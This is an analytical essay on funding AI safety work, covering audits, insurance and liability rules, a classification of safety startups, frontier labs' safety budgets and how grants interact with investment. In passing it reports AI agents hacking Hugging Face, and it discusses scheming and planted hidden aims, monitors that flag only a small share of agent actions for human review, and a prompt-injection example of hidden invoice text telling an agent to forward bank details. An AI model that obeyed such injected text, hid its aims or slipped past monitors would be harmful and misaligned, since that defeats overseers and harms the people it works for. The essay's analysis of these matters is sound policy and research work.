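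Some of the demand already exists without legislation. In September 2026 AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. On 3 December the White House set dates for them, and Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

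The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can impose a fine without a disaster having happened, so a company can't rely on going bankrupt in a disaster to escape it. A provider with €50 billion of turnover could owe €1.5 billion. If it put the chance of that fine at one in ten, the expected cost would be €150 million, several times the $40 million at stake for the company in Baker's example. However, the company's efforts to avoid fines will reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the rules require the right things.

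Even companies that sell AI have begun to accept outside audits. OpenAI withdrew its support for an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability and backed one requiring outside audits, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that companies could opt in to certification and in return get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In the cyberattack example, that protection would reduce the company's share of the damage from 16% to nothing, so preventing the damage would depend entirely on the quality of the certification. But this year Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, called on Congress to make outside audits compulsory.

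Critics of the verifier model object that the labs would pay the verifiers. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies, whose income comes from the companies they rate. LawAI shares this concern because under most of the proposals developers would choose their own verifier as well as pay for it. A verifier known for failing developers would soon have few clients. Fathom, which wrote the model legislation based on Ball's idea, accepts in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private oversight has usually needed a public authority behind it. FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, answers to a government regulator.

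Stout would rather target misuse directly, for example by requiring identity checks for customers who want the most dangerous capabilities, and rely on the wide use of defensive AI. Existing companies could sell much of the checking and defense. But OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, so customer checks would not have caught them.

### Liability and insurance

LawAI's alternative is to require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. Trout writes that an insurer can make its clients more careful by monitoring them, charging riskier companies more, refusing to cover those that ignore its safety standards, and making clients pay the first part of any claim. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company with cover has less to lose and may take less care. Insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research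 in some industries, but in others they have underpriced risks to win business or rewarded box-ticking.

Trout thinks that frontier AI could be one of the better cases, but only with a carefully designed legal requirement. Trout's ideal is a single specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by its customers, that covers a few large developers for the catastrophic risks ordinary policies exclude. Trout would bar a lab from setting up its own private insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the article.

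Suppose a law required Ball's example company to carry $100 billion of cover, and the chance of a disaster that used it up was 1 in 10,000 a year. The premium would be about $10 million a year before the insurer's costs and profit, so a monitoring system that halved the risk would save the company $5 million a year. That would give the company a real incentive to buy monitoring every year, instead of only after a disaster. But halving the risk of a $5 trillion attack is worth $250 million a year to society, so the company's savings would be 2% of the monitoring's value to society. Real premiums for such an uncertain risk would probably be higher, and so would the discounts.

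Insurers also need a way to tell safe labs from dangerous ones. According to an article in Fortune (2026), they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks, and mandatory verification would give them one. The insurance and verification markets would have to grow together.

A different proposal would raise the limit on what the industry can lose by making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them can pay. A legal scholar makes this proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and in the Lawfare article. Five companies worth $800 billion each could cover up to $4 trillion, or 80% of the damage in Ball's example instead of 16%. Each would then have a reason to pay for checks on the others. Because they compete fiercely, they would probably need an independent body to inspect their systems.

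Heavier liability could also lead companies to build too little, if they pay for all the harm they cause outsiders but collect only part of the good. A model that helps to cure a disease, for example, benefits many people who never pay the lab. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers ordinary negligence law for AI, partly because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders. This is a reason for care in setting the level of liability for releasing a model, but a weaker objection to a lab spending another $22 million on safety.

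### What a rule can make people buy

A rule works best when it requires something that already exists and that an inspector can check. Laws like the FRONTIER Act could therefore create paying customers for services that bear on catastrophic risk: security reviews of a lab's systems, tests of whether a model gives expert help with biological weapons, monitoring of the agents a lab uses internally, and investigations after accidents. A rule could also require the lab to publish the results, which would make companies pay for a public good they would not have funded voluntarily.

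There would be few customers, since only six companies have made the White House commitments. If each spent $20 million a year on outside audits, the market would be worth $120 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone granted in 2025. Companies that can also sell to ordinary businesses would survive more easily than those that serve only the labs.

Writing a useful rule about hidden aims is much harder. The best tool in *AuditBench* still missed the planted behaviour in about four out of ten attempts. A lab could meet a legal duty to "test for scheming" by using that tool and reporting that it found nothing, and an auditor would have no better method to compare it with. Somebody has to invent a better method first, and they can't sell it to meet a legal requirement until regulators accept that it works. Regulators could shorten the wait by promising to raise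 the standard as tests improve, which would give investors a reason to fund some of this work before it pays.

Audits and insurance can do little to support research that may never lead to a test, such as agent foundations and other theoretical work, studies of whether scheming will appear in future models, and work on what the standards should be. A lab could legally pay for the work on standards, but its critics would have good reason to distrust the result.

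## How much commercial spending touches catastrophic-risk problems

Specialist AI safety companies raised about $777 million between January and early September 2026. None of it went to companies that meet a strict test, which counts only those whose main product exists to prevent a catastrophe. About three-quarters went to companies whose methods could help prevent one after more work, and the rest went to companies with no clear link to catastrophic risk. Counting one company, Goodfire, as meeting the strict test would raise the strict share to 19%.

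These figures leave out the frontier labs, which may well spend more on safety research than all the specialist startups together.

### The test for each class

The test is based on a company's main product rather than its founders' beliefs, because a founder can worry about human extinction and still run a company that sells leak filters.

A company counts as focused on catastrophic risk if it built its main product to find or stop a failure that could lead to mass death or permanent loss of human control. Such failures include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended networks on its own, or hiding its aims from its testers.

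A company's work could carry over to catastrophic risk if its product deals with ordinary failures but the same method would work on a catastrophic one after a specific change, such as new training examples or a lower alarm threshold. The product must also act on an AI system's inputs, internal workings or behavior. Without that condition every firewall would qualify, because frontier labs need firewalls too.

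The other companies have no clear link to catastrophic-risk problems. Some sell excellent products, and a few could help a lab indirectly, but investment in them is poor evidence of spending on those problems.

The middle category is the least certain of the three because it relies on Hobbhahn's largely untested claim that lessons from common failures transfer to rare ones.

### What twelve companies sell

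| Company | Main product | Main buyers | Money raised | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyera | Finding and protecting sensitive data | Large companies | $1.4 billion announced in 2026 | No clear link |
| LMArena | Ratings of AI models | AI developers | $250 million in two rounds | No clear link |
| Noma Security | Security for AI systems and agents | Large companies | $100 million in one round | Could carry over |
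| Zenity | Security for AI agents | Large companies | $125 million in August 2026 | Could carry over |
| HiddenLayer | Protection for AI systems while they run | Large companies | $100 million in September 2026 | Could carry over |
| WitnessAI | Monitoring of how staff and agents use AI | Large companies | $58 million in early 2026 | Could carry over |
| Lakera | Filters against manipulated prompts | Companies with AI applications | $20 million in July 2024, then sold | Could carry over |
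| Goodfire | Tools for reading and changing what happens inside models | Organisations that build or study models | $150 million in early 2026 | Could carry over |
| Theorem | Proofs that software is correct | Software developers | $6 million in January 2026 | Could carry over |
| Irregular | Security tests of frontier models | Frontier labs | $80 million in September 2025 | Aimed at catastrophe |
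| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming, and a monitor for coding agents | Labs and software developers | No round in the 2026 count | Both of the last two |
| Gray Swan | Attack tests and filters | Labs and other companies | No round in the 2026 count | Both of the last two |

Cyera has raised the most money and is the hardest to classify. Most of its work would be the same for a customer that used no AI, so it falls under "no clear link". It arguably belongs in a higher category because access control works even on an agent with aims of its own.

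Noma, Zenity, HiddenLayer and WitnessAI work on AI systems directly. Such products typically list the models and agents that a company's staff have set up, sometimes without telling the security department. They watch what those systems do and block actions that break the company's rules. A frontier lab could use similar monitoring on the agents that write its training code, but it would need different rules. A rule against sending account numbers outside a bank is easy to turn into software, while a rule against weakening the next model's safety tests is harder because it covers a huge range of actions, many of which look like ordinary bug fixes.

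Lakera's filters target manipulated prompts. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden line of white text telling a company's agent to forward the firm's bank details. The agent may obey because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. A filter like the bank's, applied to incoming text instead of replies, can stop such messages. It could also protect a lab's agents from outsiders, or catch requests for help with a pathogen. It would not stop an agent that schemes without any outside manipulation.

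Investors seem to have lost interest in companies that sell only such filters. New Market Pitch counts four funding rounds for them totaling about $51 million in 2024, three totaling about $21 million in 2025, and none in the first five months of 2026. The filters have mostly become a feature of larger monitoring and governance products, so their use may be spreading even though funding for companies that sell only filters has dried up.

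Irregular is the clearest example of a startup focused on catastrophic risks. Testers in this field build a copy of a company's network with known weaknesses, let a model try to break in, and record how far it gets and how much help it needs. A lab can use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release and what protection it needs. The same tests help the lab defend itself against ordinary spies and criminals, so it has a reason to pay for them even apart from catastrophic risk.

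Gray Swan, founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, runs public contests that pay people to break AI models and sells protection based on what it learns. Apollo Research has a similar mix. Its tests for scheming are aimed at catastrophic risk, while its product Watcher is among those that could also help with that risk. Dividing either company's money between the two classes would require knowing how much each side of the business costs.

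Goodfire works on interpretability, which studies the numbers a model computes between reading a question and writing an answer. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that go with a particular idea, such as a legal term or a false statement. They then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is better evidence than a match alone. A customer could use this to find out why its model keeps making a certain mistake. One of the main hopes for interpretability is to find a pattern that shows when a model is deceiving its testers, but customers can buy the tools for more ordinary reasons.

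Theorem uses AI to produce mathematical proofs about software. A developer first writes down what a program must do, for instance that a sorting program must return the same items in ascending order. A proof then shows that this holds for every possible list, not just the ones tested. If AI agents write most of the world's code, buyers will want cheap ways to trust it. A lab could use the same method on the sandbox, the closed environment in which it tests agents. But the proof covers only what the developer wrote down, so a sandbox proved correct still fails if someone leaves the machine connected to the internet.

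LMArena's ratings measure which answers people prefer, so a model that hid its aims well could rank first. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a venture capital firm, invested in LMArena, Goodfire and the monitoring company Fiddler AI in early 2026. New Market Pitch says these investments share the theme of making AI measurable, which would explain why investors don't separate the companies the way a donor would.

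### The low share and the high share

Nine of the twelve rounds behind the $777 million are on New Market Pitch's list for January to May, and the other three are Onyx's, Zenity's and HiddenLayer's. None of the twelve companies built its main product to address catastrophic failures, so the low estimate of the share that touches catastrophic-risk problems is zero.

Eight of the funding rounds could support work that carries over to catastrophic-risk problems: Goodfire ($150 million), Zenity ($125 million), Onyx ($113 million), HiddenLayer ($100 million), WitnessAI ($58 million), Fiddler AI ($30 million), AIM Intelligence ($7 million) and Galtea ($3.2 million). AIM Intelligence attacks AI systems to find their weak points, and Galtea sells software for testing them. The eight rounds total $586 million, or 75% of the $777 million raised overall.

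The remaining $191 million went to LMArena ($150 million) and to three makers of AI risk platforms, JetStream Security ($34 million), OpenBox AI ($5 million) and Skipr ($2 million). Risk platforms mainly show managers what AI their company uses and keep records for auditors. Some also include controls on agents, but reclassifying all three companies would add only five percentage points.

The wide total is the $10.6 billion that Crunchbase counted for all cybersecurity startups in the first half of 2026. Onyx, Zenity and HiddenLayer raised their money after June, so only the $248 million raised by the other five companies could be part of that total. That is 2.3% of it.

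| Share of the money | Specialist companies, January to early September 2026 | All cybersecurity startups, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at catastrophe (low share) | 0% | 0% |
| Low share if Goodfire counts as aimed | 19% | 1.4% |
| Aimed or could carry over (high share) | 75% | 2.3% |
| High share if LMArena could carry over | 95% | 3.8% |
| High share if Cyera could carry over | not a specialist | 8.0% |

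Each reclassification moves a large amount of money. Reclassifying Goodfire, which moves $150 million, is reasonable because Hobbhahn named it as an example of an AGI safety product and alignment researchers want its kind of tool. Adding Cyera's $600 million June round would more than triple the high estimate of the share of the wide total, to 8% ($848 million of $10.6 billion).

The last column is approximate. Crunchbase may not classify Goodfire as a security company. If it doesn't, Goodfire's $150 million should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the high share falls to about 0.9%. Under any of these estimates, more than 90% of cybersecurity investment has no clear link to catastrophic AI risk.

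The low share was above zero in 2025 because Irregular raised $80 million, which is 13% of the $626 million that New Market Pitch counts for specialists that year and 0.4% of Crunchbase's $18 billion. The high share assumes, most generously, that every specialist except LMArena and Airia had a method that could carry over. The remaining specialists raised $426 million, or 68% of the specialist total and 2.4% of the wide total. Counting Cyera's $940 million as well would bring the wide share to 7.6%. The high shares are therefore similar in both years, and the low share depends on whether one or two particular companies raised money.

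New Market Pitch places Goodfire under "model robustness tools". That category had no qualifying rounds in 2024, but its companies raised about $100 million in 2025 (16% of specialist funding) and $150 million in the first five months of 2026 (34%). Investors have become willing to fund research on how models work internally, although the entire 2026 figure comes from one round.

The high share also overstates what reaches catastrophic risk, because someone still has to pay to adapt the methods that "could carry over." If companies in that class spend half of their $586 million on research and engineering, and a tenth of that on making their methods work against extreme failures, about $29 million would go to catastrophic risk. That is less than a fifth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Both fractions are guesses, and the second is probably too high for a company whose customers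 are banks.

### What the frontier labs spend on safety

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

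Converting that share into dollars requires a figure for total spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at a yearly rate, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI. That total covers answering customers' questions as well as research, so six percent of it, about $600 million a quarter, is an upper limit on safety computing rather than an estimate.

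If research and development took a quarter of the $40 billion computing bill, and safety work took 6% of that quarter, safety work would cost about $600 million a year, almost as much as all specialist companies raised in 2025. If research took about 42% of the bill, safety work would match the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Anthropic's computing cost $433 million in 2023, so at the same 6%, safety work would have cost at most $26 million that year, even if research had taken the whole bill.

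The 6% figure also covers only one week, and a large training run that week would have lowered it. Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, which raises the same problem as the venture totals. Teaching a model to refuse abusive requests, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Outsiders may be able to check the figure, because Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

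However, safety's share of Anthropic's research budget could be well above its 6% share of computing power, because the computing figure leaves out salaries and safety research uses relatively little computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements, relays Anthropic's caution that the computing share can't represent its total safety effort. A researcher who spends a month designing a test for hidden aims may use few chips, while a training run can occupy thousands of them around the clock.

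The same report describes a safety cost that has little to do with research. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked around 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for a closer look. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

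Anthropic can handle far more alerts than a business customer would tolerate because software does nearly all of the sorting. But people read only about one in 2,000 flagged conversations, so a subtle act of sabotage would have to rank near the top for a person to see it. The figures don't include how many bad actions the monitors miss.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and estimated that new monitoring would take about 20% more computing power. A job that costs $100 million in computing would cost $120 million with monitoring. Anthropic's 6% is safety work as a share of research computing, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that OpenAI spends three times as much. OpenAI's decision shows that a lab will accept a large bill for safety after its own agents have embarrassed it, as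 OpenAI's had the month before.

A lab can also withdraw such funding. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The promise covered four years, but OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could expose its safety budget to pressure from shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes several protections. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. A separate share gives the seven founders 50.1%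 of the votes on most other matters.

These arrangements protect the judgement of particular people but don't set an amount to spend on safety. A duty to balance interests would allow spending 3%, or 12%.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was less reassured after reading the whole filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and mentions existential risk only briefly. He reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which looks to him like a sound governance body but not a safety body. A prospectus is a legal document written to sound like other prospectuses, so its tone is weak evidence about a research budget and better evidence of what Anthropic thinks its future shareholders want to hear.

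### Which safety research pays for a lab

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most systematic attempt to work out what labs have a business reason to study. Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and a public archive of research papers for work that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers and put each into the single category that suited it best.

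| Research topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 | 3% |
| Models with deliberately planted faults | 1 | 1% |
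| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Of the 80 papers, 50 are on human feedback or interpretability and 10 are on robustness. All three kinds of work could carry over to catastrophic risk, in the sense used for startups. The other 20 papers study a dangerous ability or behaviour directly, or try to rule one out by design, so about a quarter of the labs' published safety work was aimed at catastrophic risk. Paper counts are a crude measure of spending, since one paper may cost a few thousand dollars and another several million. Still, a quarter is more than the low share of startup money in either year, even with Goodfire counted as aimed at catastrophic risk.

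Delaney and colleagues knew that labs keep some research private, because a method that also makes a model more capable could help a competitor, and a paper on how to break safeguards could help an attacker. They therefore asked whether a lab would benefit from work on each topic even without publishing it. They considered whether the work improves the company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation, or makes its products more useful.

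Training on human feedback does well on all three, but more ambitious versions don't. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue opposite sides so that a human judge can assess a question too hard to answer alone. Debate may matter a lot once models surpass their judges' knowledge, but in 2024 it did little for chatbots already on sale.

Three topics had few or no papers, and companies had no prospect of a much stronger business reason to study them: model organisms (models with deliberately planted faults), the safety of several interacting AI systems, and safety by design, which tries to build systems with formal guarantees about their behaviour.

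Events since 2024 allow a partial check on these predictions. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling possibly misaligned systems, but they left the topic off their list of those that labs would continue to neglect. By August 2026, Anthropic was screening a billion agent decisions a month and OpenAI was accepting a fifth more computing for monitoring. The incentive test's prediction was correct here, since labs now run many agents on their own systems and a misbehaving one costs them money directly.

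The analysis by Delaney and colleagues did worse on research into planted faults. *AuditBench* is research of this kind, and it came almost entirely from people with ties to Anthropic. Anthropic paid for work with little obvious commercial use, perhaps because of its employees' own priorities. Delaney and colleagues had deliberately left such priorities out because they doubted that founders' values would translate predictably into research budgets, and thought that rising financial stakes might make the labs more driven by profit.

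### Topics that neither startups nor labs pay for

A few topics seem to have no commercial backer of any size, although the boundary moves and some money reaches most of them.

Safety by design is the clearest example of a catastrophic-risk problem that commercial spending barely touches. The labs have invested heavily in one way of building AI, and a rival design with better safety guarantees would have to catch up before anyone bought it. Startups such as Theorem can prove that ordinary software behaves correctly because a programmer can state exactly what, for example, a sorting program must do. Nobody knows how to specify as exactly that a model will never help to kill large numbers of people. Until someone does, there is no product to sell, and the research is too speculative for a fund that wants its money back within a few years.

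Interaction between different companies' AI systems is a less obvious gap. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI has a strong reason to study how its own agents behave in groups, so the old finding of no papers on this subject is probably out of date. But each lab sees only its own side of an exchange between its agent and another lab's. Suppose two trading firms use agents from different developers, and each agent reacts to the other's sales by selling faster until prices crash. Each firm could buy a monitor that finds nothing wrong with its own agent, and neither developer would have broken a rule. Understanding the crash would require records from both firms, which no single customer can supply.

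Labs also have little incentive to look for problems in products they already sell. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a conflict between profit and careful safety research on deployed systems, since a damaging result can drive away customers or bring in regulators. One of its examples is Character.ai, which faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. The paper also argues that companies' disclosures focus on malicious users and pass over equivalent harm from the companies' own commercial choices.

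Those harms are terrible for a family but are not catastrophes in the sense used here. Labs also sometimes publish unwelcome results, such as Anthropic's monitoring figures. The argument is stronger for research that would most likely find that a lab should withdraw its best-selling model, or that a test it based a release on doesn't work.

The most awkward gap in commercial spending concerns the labs' own leaders. One danger Berger and Oehlsen list is that someone uses AI to entrench an authoritarian regime. A secret loyalty, like some of the behaviours planted in *AuditBench*, would make a model useful for that. A lab will gladly pay to find a loyalty planted by a foreign government or a disgruntled employee, but it has much less reason to pay outsiders to check whether its own executives ordered one. Governments that buy AI for their armed forces might pay for such a check, but each would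 care most about loyalties that threatened it, and a government planning to misuse the model would not want a check.

Theoretical work such as agent foundations, and the question of how much risk a lab should be allowed to take, complete the list.

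## Whether commercial money replaces grants, builds on them or competes with them

No one sells agent foundations research, so donors who fund it need not worry that investors will get there first. But investors already fund some of the same work as donors in monitoring, testing, interpretability and software proofs. They might have funded a project anyway, making the grant redundant, or they may take over a project that a grant started and make it much bigger. Their companies may also hire the researchers a donor hoped to support.

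Each effect should produce different evidence. If investors replace donors, grants in areas that companies also serve should lead to little extra work. If investors build on grants, organisations that started with donations should later raise larger sums. If the two compete, pay should rise and researchers should leave nonprofits for companies.

### What a grant adds

A simple formula gives the amount of work that would not have happened without a grant:

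added work = grant × (1 − share that others would have paid)

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a team that is building a monitor for coding agents. Investors are interested in this market, as recent funding rounds for Zenity and HiddenLayer show. If investors would have covered 90% of the cost anyway, the donor adds only $1 million of work.

Now suppose the donor pays $10 million for free public data on how fast AI is advancing. Companies often have little reason to produce such data, as Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) notes when describing its support for Epoch AI. If others would have covered 5% of the cost, the grant adds $9.5 million of work. The monitor is the better choice only if a dollar of monitoring does at least 9.5 times as much good as a dollar of data.

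Nobody can observe the share that others would have paid, so a donor can only guess it from whether similar teams have raised money. The share also changes with the date. If investors would have paid for the monitor two years later, the grant made it available two years sooner, which could be worth a lot if very capable AI arrives soon.

The effect of a grant also depends on which funder it displaces. An investor who misses the chance to fund the monitor will probably back another startup, perhaps one that sells privacy tools to consumers. A donor who finds a project already funded will usually pick another safety project. A grant that displaces another donor therefore takes much less money away from safety work than one that displaces an investor.

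The share can be negative. Many of the organisations that Coefficient Giving supports, especially in policy, want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. When a new donor gives a dollar, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, can give about a dollar more. The share in the formula is then −1, so a $10 million grant adds $20 million of work. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it made this argument, but the reasoning is sound for groups that keep to such a limit. Investors can't help a policy group in this way, because it has no equity to sell them.

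The yearly totals show no sign of investors driving donors out. Specialist AI safety companies raised about twice as much in the first eight months of 2026 as in all of 2024, while Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 are on course to be six times their 2024 level. Both may have grown because rapid progress in AI alarms customers and donors. The totals also don't show whether a particular grant paid for something an investor also wanted.

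### Work that prevents a warning

Grants can also replace money that AI companies would later have spent themselves. A company spends on safety as long as doing so is profitable, and a public failure makes more spending profitable. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI accepted about a fifth more computing for monitoring. If grant-funded researchers had given it a monitor good enough to stop the hack, OpenAI would probably not have accepted that expense.

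In the formula, this makes the share larger than one. Suppose donors spend $20 million on monitoring for a lab and so prevent an embarrassing accident that would have led the lab to spend another $100 million on safety. The share that others would have paid is 5, and the added work is $20 million × (1 − 5), or minus $80 million. Governments would also have lost a reason to act. (The sum leaves out the damage the accident would have done, which could easily be larger than $80 million.)

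Long-shot alignment research doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't make today's failures less visible and no company would take it up after an accident. The same is true of research on verifying treaties, that is, on how one country could check that another isn't secretly training a banned model. Political advocacy becomes more useful after an accident, because politicians then look for people who warned them and have a plan ready.

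The argument applies only while AI systems are too weak to take control. After that, a failure could itself be the catastrophe, and good monitoring inside the labs becomes far more important. Nobody knows when that will happen, and a donor who waits until then to fund monitoring may be too late. Even before then, the direction of the effect is unclear, because leaving small failures alone might prompt safety work that prevents a larger and more persuasive one.

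There is also little evidence that companies respond to accidents with lasting effort. OpenAI's extra monitoring is one case, but it is only months old, and a lab could just as easily fix only the hole its agents used. Some technical work also makes warnings clearer. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, for example, probably made other companies more concerned. So a donor who accepts the argument has reason to avoid funding ordinary safeguards that labs will soon want, but not technical safety research in general.

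### From grant to company

Donations funded Apollo Research's early growth. When it introduced itself in 2023, it had starter funding and operated under Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit whose charitable status it shared. It estimated that it could use another $4 million to $6 million. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported it that June and later recommended another $2,178,700 for its general costs.

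In January 2026 Apollo Research became a company and raised a seed round led by the investment firm 50Y. Apollo says investors wanted to put in more than it would take. The investors included Macroscopic Ventures, one of the larger AI safety donors, so some of this commercial money came from a philanthropic donor.

When Apollo moved from a nonprofit to a company, the company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by a valuation firm Apollo had hired. If the company had taken over the software and methods without paying, its new shareholders would have received for free what donors had funded. Apollo had told donors since 2023 that it might make the change. It says the nonprofit will spend its remaining money on its original mission, perhaps on the science of scheming or on how to govern the risk of losing control of AI.

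Apollo Research has investors, but donors still pay for part of its research and governance work. In September 2026 it argued that outside testers need the same access as a lab's own employees, because a test of the finished model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier, as in the Hugging Face case. Few software developers would pay for that kind of work. A new $10 million grant for Watcher, Apollo's monitor, would probably add little to total funding, while a grant for the work on outside testers could add nearly its full amount.

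Theorem followed a similar path. Coefficient Giving supported it as a research nonprofit working on proofs that AI-written code is correct. It then became a startup backed by Y Combinator, a programme for new companies. Elicit also began as a nonprofit and spun off a company. In Manifund's essay on choosing between a nonprofit and a company, lead writer Carol says Elicit and Apollo both gave the ability to grow as their reason for the change.

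Hobbhahn compares this path with that of solar power, which moved from universities to companies because it needed scientific discoveries before it needed factories. The comparison fits Theorem, whose customers already want correct code, much better than it fits a theory of when models scheme, because nobody yet knows what product such a theory would lead to.

Halcyon Futures, which helps people start organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, reports the largest figure for funding that followed early support. It gives nonprofits up to $3 million to start and usually invests up to $5 million in companies. According to Manifund, Halcyon counts 30 new organisations and $500 million in follow-on funding, an average of about $17 million each. The total doesn't separate investment from later grants, or AI safety from the other two fields. A few organisations may have raised most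 of it.

A more basic problem is that Halcyon picks promising founders, many of whom would have raised money without it. A 2017 study by the economist Sabrina Howell avoided this problem in energy research. The US Department of Energy ranks small companies that apply for research grants, and Howell compared those just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups were nearly alike, except that one got about $150,000. The grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. Howell concluded that the money helped because companies used it to build prototypes, not because winning impressed investors.

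Public money also increases private research in medicine. Pierre Azoulay and three other economists found in 2019 that an extra $10 million from the US National Institutes of Health led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. If the public money had only replaced research that companies would have done anyway, the increase would have been close to zero.

These studies cover fields where a company can own the result, as a device or a patent. They apply fairly well to monitors, testing software and proof tools, but poorly to research that mainly produces warnings anyone can repeat.

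### Donors who act like investors

Coefficient Giving now looks for founders much as venture investors do. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start organisations that tackle catastrophic risks from AI. Manifund lists three sizes of funding: $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest projects, $2 million to $20 million for the next stage, and $20 million to more than $200 million for those ready to expand. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes the problems it wants founders to tackle as basic ones "that no one owns", and gives aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors as models. Founders who work on such problems are the least likely to find an investor.

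Many founders don't know at the start whether their work will sell. Hobbhahn has suggested funding a six-month trial, with the money converting to shares if the founders set up a company and to a donation if they set up a nonprofit. A few programmes already do something similar. BlueDot's small seed grants can go to companies in some cases, and the 50 people who have been through its five-day incubator have raised more than $10 million in outside funding.

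Donors can also act as customers. In a reply to readers of Carol's essay, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, proposed that large donors should mostly pay for good work after it is done. New organisations would register as companies, and investors would bear the early risk in the hope of a share of the later payment. Commercial money would then build on future grants, and investors would have to trust donors to pay, perhaps years later, for results that no other customer wants. Chen admits that judging past work and dividing credit among groups would be difficult.

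The Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying something like this on a small scale. It has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections in which rival AI labs help check one another's security. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million and will add up to $5 million more if other donors give twice what he adds. If they give the full $10 million, the prize will reach $20 million.

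The most direct way for a donor to enter the market is to buy shares. Foundations can make loans and buy shares for charitable purposes, but few do, according to *A grant isn’t always the right tool* (Anderson and Brown, 2026). These investments appeal to foundations because any money returned can support more charity.

Coefficient Giving wants to support companies at scale and recover some of the value it creates. Its rule is to give its shares in those companies to the Against Malaria Foundation immediately, so that value goes to a different cause, though it may choose other recipients in future. Grants will remain its main way of giving. The Against Malaria Foundation warns its supporters that the shares will not produce cash for some time.

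This kind of investment reduces the AI safety budget as much as a grant of the same size would. If Coefficient Giving puts $10 million into a startup and later sells the shares for $30 million, the $30 million goes to buying mosquito nets, and the AI safety budget is still $10 million smaller. Coefficient Giving gives up the chance to reinvest the proceeds in AI safety so that its policy work stays independent.

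The formula applies to investments as well as grants. In *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing*, Hillebrandt and Halstead require that the company do good and that the investor add money others would not have provided. When investors want to buy more shares than a company will sell, an investment usually fails the second test, because a donor who buys $1 million of shares mostly displaces another buyer. The donor may still make a difference by not pressing the company to drop its least profitable research, as another investor might.

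In the best-known case, Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large round. Tallinn has since said that Anthropic could certainly have raised as much without them, perhaps on better terms. He thought that having investors who cared about safety might have helped the company recruit early staff, but wasn't sure. By his account, their money added almost nothing to Anthropic's budget.

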